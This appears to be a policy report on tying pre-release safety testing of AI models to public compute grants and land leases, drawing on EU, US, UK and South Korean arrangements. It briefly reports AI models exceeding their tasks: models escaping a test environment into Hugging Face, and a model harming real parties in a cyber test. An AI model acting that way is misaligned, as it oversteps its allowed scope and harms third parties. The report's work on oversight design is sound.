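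The Korean project shows why a field trigger is useful. Naver Cloud said that the HyperCLOVA X version would specialise in defence and the EXAONE version in offensive capabilities. The 6 × 10^24 FLOP provided by the state is below the EU's threshold, but a model built for offensive cyber work is an obvious candidate for safety testing.

The selection process focused on criteria other than safety testing. The ministry allocated 30 points for technical capability and experience, 30 for development goals and 40 for marketability and impact, according to Money Today. The consortium plans trials in seven sectors, including energy, finance and defence, but The Korea Times describes these as a way to strengthen security in critical industries, which is different from testing what an attacker could do with the models. The ministry had not signed the contract when it announced the winner, so it could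 still have added a safety test.

The boundaries between research fields are unclear, and applicants choose how to describe their work. A model that finds software flaws so that engineers can repair them can find the same flaws for an attacker. General-purpose models also acquire cyber and biological skills outside the project's stated aims. A trigger based on research field therefore misses risks that come with general ability, which compute thresholds catch better.

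Although Sastry and colleagues accept that small specialised models can be dangerous, they advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy. This advice applies less to grants, because applicants have chosen to ask the state for help and have already explained their projects. But testing every small biology project would waste the testers' time. An agreement could require testing if a model passes a compute threshold, works in a listed field or scores highly on the automated questions. It could exempt projects whose output plainly cannot cause serious harm.

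### Where the EU AI Act already applies

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. A British or Korean recipient of public compute could therefore have duties under both the Act and its agreement with its own government.

The duties on these models began on 2 August 2025. As a rough guide, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. Both grants in the calculations above are large enough to train such a model. Its developer must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. If training uses more than 10^25 FLOP, the developer must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and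 protect the model against theft and attack. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold. That may be before training starts, because developers allocate compute in advance.

Enforcement began a year later, on 2 August 2026. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), amendments postponed the rules for certain high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. They did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, although developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

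Article 92, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, allows the EU's AI Office to evaluate a model in two situations: when the developer's information is not enough to judge whether it has complied, or to investigate systemic risks. Neither ground makes testing a routine step before release. News coverage has made the power sound closer to a testing condition. For example, Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. A further regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out how developers must give access and how the Commission appoints outside experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

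So far the Commission has mostly had to react. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face from a test environment. *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

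The developer of a model above 10^25 FLOP already has to evaluate it, so a testing condition would mainly add a fixed date and an outside tester. The agreement could accept the documents from that evaluation, since a second full set would add work for little benefit. The government could then spend its time on checks that the developer cannot do well, such as those that need classified knowledge.

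The condition would add more for smaller models. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, but a specialised model might be dangerous in one field without meeting that standard. Some models fall outside these rules. The Commission's examples include systems that only forecast weather or play chess, and by the same reasoning a model that only designs proteins would probably be outside too. So would a research model that its makers never put on the market. Universities and young companies train many such models on public compute, and the testing condition could be the only reason anyone outside the project examines these models before others use them.

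## Turning voluntary testing agreements into contract terms

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let the US government test their models before release, although no law requires it. An official who wanted to make testing a condition of using public compute, or of leasing public land, would probably start from these agreements. But the published terms are brief and leave open most of what a contract would have to settle.

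### American agreements with developers

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, made the first two agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, quotes their central term, that each company would give the institute access to its "major new models" before and after release. According to the briefing, the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier company. Because the term covers only "major" new models, a company could also honestly decide that a distilled model, or an update to a model already on sale, does not qualify.

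In May 2026 CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part. NIST announced at the time that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

CAISI had also renegotiated its two older agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed that both partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The government had changed the terms without losing either company, which might have been harder with a binding contract. But outsiders could not easily learn what had changed.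 In June, the trade publication CIO Dive reported that NIST had taken the May announcement off its website without explanation. That page was one of the few official descriptions of the terms.

### The framework for the most capable models

President Trump created another route to testing when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under section 3(a), security agencies develop a classified benchmark to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

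Section 3(b) required officials to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether a model in development meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure who want to fix their systems before attackers get the same tools. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

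The 30-day testing period is a maximum, cut from 90 days in an earlier draft, and the order sets no minimum. The period ends when trusted partners receive the model, which may be some time before the public does. If a developer plans to release a model to everyone at once, the order does not make clear when the period ends.

Officials finished the voluntary testing framework by their 1 August deadline. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the official who confirmed this did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. The process covers only closed models, whose developers keep control of the weights, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, described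 how the White House previewed the text to a selected group of companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations asked for the framework to be published. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

This framework's criteria would be hard to use in a contract. A university or startup applying for public compute needs to know before it signs whether its model will need a test, and it cannot work that out from a classified threshold. The NSA also decides which models cross the threshold it sets. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because no outside expert could catch a mistake. It recommends using independent assessors from federally funded research centres, which do not depend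 on developers for money. The NSA's designation could still trigger testing under a grant agreement, but the agreement would also need a trigger that the recipient can read.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the White House obtained another set of promises in September, when Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord that Trump called morally binding. The accord covers internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. Outside auditors check whether a company's controls work, but the accord does not require a government body to test anything.

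### Britain's memorandum with OpenAI

Britain has come closer to putting infrastructure and testing in the same document. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* raises the possibility of OpenAI taking part in AI Growth Zones. Another section commits the two sides to work together to understand AI's capabilities and security risks, and suggests they might expand OpenAI's existing partnership with the AI Security Institute by developing a new programme to share technical information.

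The memorandum introduces both suggestions, building in a Growth Zone and sharing more information, with "may include", and OpenAI could do either without the other. It is voluntary and has no legal force, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and UK Government Partner on AI Infrastructure and Deployment*. To turn this into a testing requirement, the government would have to make its help with a site depend on testing and replace the general promise of cooperation with specific duties.

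### What a testing clause has to specify

The table compares the published American terms with what a binding clause would need.

| Term | Published American terms | What a contract must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the model | "Major new models", or models above a classified threshold | Which version testers receive, and how close it must be to the one released |
| Depth of access | Developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed | Whether they must do so, and whether testers may fine-tune the model or see its weights |
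| Notice | No period stated | How early the developer must warn testers that a model is coming |
| Length of the window | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | A minimum, a maximum and the event that starts the clock |
| Confidentiality | General headings such as intellectual property and nondisclosure | Who in government may see the model and the results, and for what purpose |
| Retesting | Access after release as well as before | Which changes to the model require a new test |
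| Publication | No duty to publish | What the testers may publish, when, and who can remove details |
| Remedy | None | What the government can withhold or recover if the developer does not comply |

Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, so testers may receive an early version weaker than the one the public gets. A contract could require the developer to supply the version it intends to release and to list any later changes. The testers would also need a version without safeguards.

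NIST said developers "frequently" supply such versions. This practice is useful, but a company can make an exception for an awkward model. The UK institute's 2024 list of requests could go into a contract almost unchanged. Requiring access to the weights is harder, because developers refused it in 2023 and a government that insisted on it might lose the applicants whose models it most wanted to test.

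The length of the testing window should depend on how long the tests take. In the UK institute's 2024 pilot scheme, the automated and hand-made tests together took between 14 and 28 days. Thirty days would cover both but leave little time for full expert probing. A contract could set a normal window of 30 days and allow a single extension if a result is alarming.

The testing window should start when the testers have working access. If it started when the developer sent notice, a broken login could use up a week of it. Early notice still matters because testers design many of their tests before the model arrives. A recipient of public compute could be required to give first notice when its main training run begins, since the state can see from its own usage records that a large run is under way.

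Developers will care most about confidentiality. The Congressional Research Service says companies that join the American framework may face probing questions about model architecture, training data and their own red-teaming results. It also warns that federal systems holding so much sensitive information could become a target for attackers. Executive Order 14409 lists the kinds of protection that should accompany access but leaves the details to the framework. A contract would need to name the offices that may receive results and forbid other uses, such as passing technical details to a rival that supplies the government.

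Naming the office is a sensible precaution because governments reorganise. In November ABC News carried a report that officials had recently asked staff at the American testing centre to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that political staff might alter or soften the centre's findings. Developers that had agreed to share secrets with a technical body in the Commerce Department might object to its staff reporting to the White House, as might anyone relying on the results.

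The contract should also cover harm caused during testing. In 2026 the UK institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge with its cyber safeguards off and live internet access, which was then the institute's normal practice. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A contract can state who designs the test environment, who must stop a run that goes wrong, and who compensates the people harmed. A university or a young company may not be able to afford to leave these questions until after an incident, though a large company may be willing to.

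The agreements of 2024 and 2026 both allow testing after release, but the published terms do not specify what would trigger another test. Requiring one after any change would be unworkable, since companies alter their models constantly. A better contract term might list specific triggers, such as new training above a stated amount of compute, a new tool that lets the model act on other systems, and any weakening of the safeguards.

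Contracts also need a rule on publication, because the people who run a testing body can change their minds about publishing. Members of Congress began asking in August why the American centre had suddenly stopped releasing its reports. A contract could let the testing body publish a summary a fixed number of days after the model's release, once the developer has had a chance to flag trade secrets and dangerous details. Without such a term, the developer can object to each report separately.

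The choice of remedy affects how seriously a recipient takes the other terms. Governments already deliver compute in stages, so the simplest remedy is to withhold the last stage until the testers have received the model. South Korea's ministry, for example, plans to hand over chips for its cybersecurity model in stages. A government that can withhold the last stage does not have to go to court or reclaim computing time that the developer has already used.

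### The power to add the terms

A US agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, so a testing clause needs a basis in law. Executive Order 14409 does not provide one. Its testing framework is voluntary, and section 3(c) rules out reading it as authority for a mandatory licence. The Congressional Research Service describes it as part of an approach built largely on powers that agencies already have. An official drafting a grant would therefore check whether the statute that created the grant programme lets the agency set conditions, and whether safety testing serves the programme's purpose.

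The law on leasing military land is unusually broad. Section 2667 of title 10 of the US Code lets the secretary of a military department lease out land on terms that he or she thinks will promote national defence or be in the public interest. A requirement to test a model for its ability to help with cyberattacks easily fits that wording. The legal basis for adding such a requirement to grants varies more, because each grant programme has its own statute. A programme to expand academic research would support a national-security test less strongly than one to strengthen cyber defence.

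Section 2(e) of Executive Order 14409 directed budget officials to find existing grant money for applicants developing advanced AI to detect software vulnerabilities. Attackers could also use such a model, so these grants may be a suitable place for a testing clause, though the order did not require one.

The scope of the clause affects its legal risk. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The court distinguished between conditions that define what the government is paying for and conditions that use the money to control a recipient's speech outside the programme. A clause that covers only the model trained on public compute is the first kind of condition, so it is legally safer. A clause that covers every frontier model a company makes is riskier, especially if it restricts publication. It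 is uncertain how a court would treat the broader clause, partly because judges have not settled how far releasing a model counts as speech.

An agency that puts the clause in its call for applications can turn away anyone who rejects it. Adding the clause after the award usually requires the recipient's consent, unless the agreement reserved a right to change the terms. Congress could remove most of the doubt by writing the condition into the law that funds the compute.

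The government has more freedom when it is buying, because a customer can normally insist on inspecting a product. In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering requiring the Pentagon to test AI models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). In Britain, ministers can usually make contracts without a specific statute, so DSIT would probably face fewer legal obstacles than an American agency if it added a testing clause to an offer of compute.

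### Washington's request about British testing

Voluntary access can fail, as it did in September 2026. Early that month, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to some American organisations without first submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute. This was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The institute had tested OpenAI's Astra the same week.

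Later in the month it emerged that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed it. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which all went on sale on 22 September.

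By 11 October, the US government had reversed its decision. American developers could again give Britain early access to their models, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain had contributed little to the first decision and had no agreement it could enforce against the companies.

A contract might have helped, although this is conjecture. The White House made a request, which a company can refuse. A developer that depended on a British site or British compute would have had a reason to refuse, or at least to ask Washington for an exception. It could also have told American officials about its British obligations months earlier. A contract would be even more useful if a developer simply lost interest in testing, because no other government would be involved.

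American export controls could make it illegal for a developer to keep a promise to British testers, and contracts commonly excuse a party from doing something that has become illegal. The Trump administration imposed such controls on an earlier generation of Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026. Britain could still include a term that requires the developer to apply for permission to share the model and lets Britain suspend further deliveries of compute until the permission comes.

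A developer can also face American and British tests one after the other. If the US government took its full 30 days before Britain began, and the British tests took 14 to 28 days, the developer would wait 44 to 58 days to release its model. Testing in parallel would cut the wait to 30 days. A British contract should therefore set out what happens when another government asks to go first, since a developer facing two consecutive delays will be tempted to skip the tests with the smaller penalty.

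### What developers might stop giving

A contract could, however, reduce the help that developers now give voluntarily. They supply models without safeguards and allow testing in classified settings, and Anthropic published its own study of the British testing incident. If a company could lose its data-centre site over a bad result, its lawyers might advise it to answer only the questions in the contract, and engineers who now tell testers about strange behaviour might wait to be asked.

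There is no direct evidence that this would happen, because no government has yet had a frontier developer under both a binding testing clause and a voluntary agreement. The American record gives a little indirect evidence against it, since OpenAI and Anthropic both worked with the government after it put heavy pressure on them in 2026. Besides the controls on Anthropic, the government asked OpenAI in June to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, the first such request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reported that OpenAI agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later visited the White House to discuss the voluntary tests, and Anthropic later developed a programme with the government to check who may use its models in the life sciences.

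This shows that companies keep cooperating with a government that can block their products, but they might be less open with a body that only lends them chips. It is also unclear how voluntary the cooperation was. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that the White House called government approval of early-access partners voluntary, while people familiar with the matter disagreed. The Congressional Research Service has suggested that Congress examine how the action against Anthropic affects companies' willingness to comply.

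Geoffrey Irving described pressure on testers to stay on good terms with the companies. A contract could also ease that pressure, because testers with a right to test each model can ask unwelcome questions without risking their access to the next model.

Some drafting choices would reduce the risk that developers do only what the contract requires. The contract could set a minimum and leave in force any existing voluntary agreement that goes further. It could specify that a problem developers report themselves does not count as a breach. Because CAISI drafted its agreements to accommodate rapid changes in AI, the contract could also refer to the testing body's current access rules instead of copying them, with a fixed limit on the number of days.

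A promise to give the testers at least as much access as any other government would be riskier. A developer with several such contracts would have to offer any extra access it gave one government to all of them, so it might grant less.

The risk is also limited to the few large developers that have voluntary agreements a contract could weaken. Most universities and young companies that apply for public compute have never given government testers any access, so even minimal compliance would give the testers more than they get now.

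## What follows from a test result

A testing condition can let the developer decide what to do about the test findings, as clause (v) of Executive Order 14141 would have done, or it can let the state delay or forbid the model's release. How much power the state should have depends on how reliable the tests are and who would be harmed by a mistake.

### When a test result is worth having

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous enough to cause £1,000 million of harm. Its developer can release it now or first spend £30 million on safeguards that would remove the danger. Without a test, the expected harm from releasing it now is 2% of £1,000 million, or £20 million. Someone who counted all the costs would release it now, because the safeguards cost more than the expected harm.

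Now suppose a test detects a dangerous model 80% of the time and raises a false alarm about a safe one 10% of the time. The chance of an alarm is

0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.114.

Most alarms would be false, but a model that set one off would still have a 14% chance of being dangerous (0.016 ÷ 0.114). Its expected harm would be about £140 million, far more than the £30 million cost of safeguards, so buying them would be worthwhile. A model that passed would have less than a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, and releasing it would be the right choice. The expected cost with the test is 0.114 × £30 million for safeguards, plus 0.004 × £1,000 million for dangers the test misses, or £7.4 million. The test therefore lowers the expected cost by £12.6 million, before subtracting the cost of the test itself.

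All of the saving comes from the 11% of cases where the test changes the decision. If the developer had already decided to launch the model unchanged on a fixed date, the test would be worth nothing, because the expected harm would stay at £20 million.

Developers rarely pay for all the harm their models do. If this developer expected to bear a tenth of the harm, it would expect to lose only £14 million by releasing the model after an alarm. It would do better to release the model without safeguards than to spend £30 million on them, and under information-only testing nobody could stop it. But other people can act on the same report. If the company expected customers to hear that it had ignored the warning and withdraw £20 million of business, the expected cost of release would rise to £34 million, and it would buy the safeguards.

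The government can also act without the developer. Suppose officials respond to an alarm by spending £10 million to help hospitals and banks repair their software, and this halves the harm. The test is then worth £6.9 million even if the developer releases the model unchanged.

Acting on a warning is generally worthwhile when the probability of danger is greater than the cost of acting divided by the harm avoided. For the £30 million safeguards, that threshold is 3%. If acting meant abandoning a model worth £500 million, the threshold would be 50%, and a warning that implied a 14% chance of danger would not justify abandoning the model. A government therefore needs much better evidence to forbid a release than to ask for a repair.

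### Six possible consequences

The table starts with the mildest consequence and ends with the most forceful.

| Consequence | Who decides | Standard | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report to the developer | The developer | Its own safety policy | Work on a needless fix | The developer releases the model with false confidence |
| Report to government | Officials responsible for security, health or infrastructure | Whether other people need to prepare | Money spent on a threat that does not exist | Hospitals, banks and others get no warning |
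| Waiting period | The contract sets the length; the testing body may be able to extend it | Completion of the tests, or an alarming result | Lost sales, and ground lost to rivals | The wait ends and the danger remains |
| Duty to fix or explain | The developer responds, and the testing body judges the response | A specific weakness that testers can reproduce | Safeguards that obstruct honest users | The weakness stays in the product |
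| Loss of further compute | The body that allocates the compute | A breach of the agreement, or a failed evaluation | A sound project stalls | The state keeps supporting a dangerous project |
| Release veto | A minister or regulator, with an appeal to the courts | A stated level of risk | The public goes without a useful model | The release looks officially approved |

Reports impose little burden, so a government can require them even while tests are crude. But a report to government needs to reach someone who can use it. A finding about pathogens will do little good if it stays within a technology ministry.

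A waiting period is expensive because every developer pays for it, whatever the test result. If delay cost the developer in the example £1 million a day, a ten-day wait for every model would cost £10 million, slightly less than the test saves. A 30-day wait would cost more than twice what the test saves. A short wait for every model, extended if the test raises an alarm, makes more sense.

The duty to fix or explain has a precedent in Britain's corporate governance code, which lets a listed company depart from many of its provisions if it explains why. Under a similar term, an AI developer would have to repair a weakness or give written reasons for releasing the model anyway. The testers would not need to be certain of the weakness, since the developer could reply that they were wrong. If the model later caused harm, the written reasons could become evidence in a lawsuit, so the developer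 might expect to bear more of the cost. In the example, the developer would choose the safeguards once it expected to bear more than about a fifth of the cost of the harm.

Most funding bodies can withhold compute, but if a team would lose its GPUs over a bad score, it has a reason to train its model to the test and hide problems from the testers. It is better to withhold compute from a developer that refuses testing or leaves a serious weakness unfixed than from one whose model did badly.

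### The suspension of two Anthropic models

The US government has already stopped people from using a frontier model, though it used export law rather than a testing agreement. On 12 June 2026 it applied export controls to Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 had gone on sale that week. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to immediately cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

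The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that the Commerce Department used a 2018 export law. The law lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about chips bound for China, but none had been as broad as this order.

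According to Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), Anthropic said it had received no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials were worried about a way to jailbreak the models, and replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. In a statement carried by LBC (2026), it argued that applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

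Two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). This partial release was a useful compromise between a veto and a full release, and a contract could provide for one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Fox Business) reported that he cited a new evaluation of the models' "diversion risks", an export-control term for the chance that goods will reach the wrong hands. Anthropic also said it would let federal authorities test its frontier models before release.

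The public cannot tell whether this was a false alarm. If it was, the people harmed included those who defend computer systems. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration across the cybersecurity industry, where companies had begun to use such models to find and repair flaws. Officials acted only after Fable 5 was on sale. If the danger was real, testing before release might have caught it earlier, and with a written standard Anthropic would have known what it had to fix.

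### Section 3(c) and the 90-day draft

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the suspension. The order appears to disclaim any such power. Section 3(c) reads "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. A company might argue that the clause rules out a release veto in a contract for public compute or land.

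Section 3(c) of the order would not prevent a military department from putting a veto into a land lease. It withholds authority but does not prohibit anything, and it applies only to section 3, which covers the classified benchmark and the voluntary tests. The department would rely on the leasing statute instead, and section 5(a)(i), as printed in the Federal Register, leaves intact any authority that agencies already have by law. A lease term is also not clearly "mandatory" when the company can decline the lease. And a company could not enforce section 3(c) in court, because section 5(c) states that the order creates no enforceable rights.

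The government's conduct supports this reading. In June the Commerce Department required a licence for two models under a different law. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reported that the administration had disclaimed a licensing regime and then moved to create one. Still, an agency that added a veto to its leases would go against the spirit of the president's order, and the White House could tell it to stop.

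The dispute over an earlier draft of the order shows how strongly developers object to delay alone. Trump abruptly declined to sign that draft on 21 May, according to CIO Dive. It allowed reviews of up to 90 days before release, which technology executives and some of Trump's advisers thought was too long. A review could at most have delayed a model's release, and only if its developer took part. Trump said the draft "could have been a blocker" to innovation. The signed order cut the period to 30 days and otherwise changed little of substance.

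### Proposals to put a veto into law

US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a testing programme at the Energy Department and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its model, as a product or as open weights, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

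The bill sets no pass mark. The department would give the developer a report on the risks it found, and a developer that had cooperated could release a model that did badly. The bill would forbid release only to companies that refuse the test. A contract for public compute could copy this design, because officials can judge a developer's cooperation much more reliably than a model's safety. The department would also have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including any licensing requirements. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's tracking page for the bill, *S. 2938*, lists no later action.

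*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a later draft by Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar that would let the government block models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. By mid-September the senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. In a letter that week, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups urged Senate leaders to let the government set binding safety standards and to require independent audits (ARI, 2026).

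Another bill, from July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A pre-release test, by contrast, is meant to prevent emergencies.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly asked for a government veto over model releases. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should be able to block or reverse their release. Anthropic's accompanying proposal, which has the same title, would limit the rules to models above 10^25 FLOP whose developers have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Few universities or startups that need public compute would meet these thresholds.

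In October Anthropic gave lawmakers a draft bill with a stricter standard for blocking a model. The government could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Evaluators would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Testers would struggle to show before a release that a model meets this standard. They can show that it substantially helps with a cyberattack, but the harm becomes imminent only when someone is ready to use the model for an attack.

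Amodei went further in an essay on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes his proposal that the government should be able to stop internal training and use, as well as commercial releases, that present "an unacceptable risk to the public". Under his proposal, a "well-defined administrative process" would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions. "Unacceptable" is a much looser standard than the October standard, so most of the protection against such decisions would have to come from the process.

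Amodei also suggested a waiting period before a much more capable model could help develop later ones, to guard against AI systems improving themselves without human involvement. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model before using it in this way. A government that lends compute could apply the same idea by delaying a recipient's next allocation until testers have examined its latest model. The recipient could still release that model.

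China already requires a form of approval before release. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The accompanying technical standard, published in 2024, sets the pass marks. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Much of the assessment concerns political content, so it offers little guidance on setting pass marks for biological or cyber risks.

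### Arguments for and against a veto

The best argument for a veto is that developers bear only part of the harm they cause. In the earlier example, a company that expected to bear a tenth of the harm released a model even after an alarm, and a veto would have prevented the release. Amodei adds that voluntary restraint fails if a single company defects. That supports a law more than a contract, because a contract would bind only the companies that wanted public compute.

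A government may stop a model even without an agreed procedure, as the suspension in June showed. A contractual veto could also be more predictable, because the contract could specify who decides, what evidence they need and how long the decision lasts, and a developer could read those terms before accepting any compute.

However, if officials can veto a model, errors in the tests do direct harm. With the error rates in the example, 98 of every 114 alarms would be false. An official who blocked a model because of a single alarm would usually be wrong, even though a cheap repair would still have been worthwhile. Officials also have more reason to block a model than to approve it, since a disaster after approval could end a career, while the public seldom hears about the benefits lost when officials hold a model back.

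Officials could also abuse a veto for political ends. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, and Just Security notes that the June order led some people to speculate that the government was targeting the company. Without published reasons, nobody could refute this. Public compute would give officials another way to pressure a company, by hinting that its next allocation depended on its politics.

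A temporary suspension avoids some of these problems. The testing body could stop a release for a fixed period if it gave written reasons, and the suspension would lapse unless an independent panel extended it. This would give the developer time to fix the model without giving the testing body the power to block its release permanently.

### Constitutional limits in the United States

American law limits what the government can demand in return for its help, even when the applicant is free to say no. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled six to two that the government could not require groups receiving AIDS funding to adopt a policy against prostitution, because the requirement governed what they said outside the funded programme. Nobody challenged a separate rule against spending the grant on promoting prostitution.

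On that reasoning, the government can probably insist on testing a model it paid to train. A veto over the model's release is less secure legally. In 1991 a federal district court in Washington struck down a clause in a government contract for research on an artificial heart device. The clause required Stanford University to get official approval before its researchers published preliminary findings. The court held that this violated the researchers' freedom of speech, even though the government was paying for the work. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling, but a university that had to hold back a model would cite it.

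The form of release could also matter. A researcher who posts model weights alongside a paper appears to be publishing research, while a company that charges for API access appears to be selling a service, which the government can regulate more freely. A veto would be easiest to defend if it covered only commercial access to the funded model, set a precise standard, and allowed a quick appeal to a judge. Testing without a veto raises fewer constitutional problems because the developer can still publish.

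### South Korea's staged eliminations

South Korea already withdraws state support from AI developers after periodic evaluations. In August 2025, its science ministry chose five consortia to build national foundation models and set aside about 200 billion won ($136 million) for chips, data and staff. It planned to eliminate teams every six months until two remained in the first half of 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Gov’t to conduct 1st evaluation of national AI foundation model project*. Each team aimed to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's top models.

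A team that leaves the project loses a substantial benefit. Asia Business Daily's *Only the Top 2 Will Survive* reported that renting 1,000 GPUs for one team in the second half of 2025 would cost the government 31 billion won, or about $21 million at the same exchange rate.

The ministry announced its first results in January 2026. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* reports that the scoring gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for a review by ten outside specialists and 25 for a trial by 49 experienced users. LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7.

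Safety counted, but only slightly. It was one of five topics in a set of benchmarks worth 10 points, along with mathematics, reasoning, long-text understanding and reliability. If the topics carried equal weight, safety was worth 2 points out of 100, far less than the 10.5 points that separated LG from the average. The newspaper reported no role for the Korean AI Safety Institute in the scoring.

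The ministry eliminated two teams, NC AI and Naver Cloud. It disqualified Naver for using existing open-source components to process video and audio, because the originality rule required teams to train their models from newly initialised weights. Both teams had ten days to appeal, and Naver chose not to return to the competition. Originality was a minimum requirement, so a high score elsewhere could not make up for failing it. The ministry could treat safety the same way and remove any team that did not fix a serious weakness.

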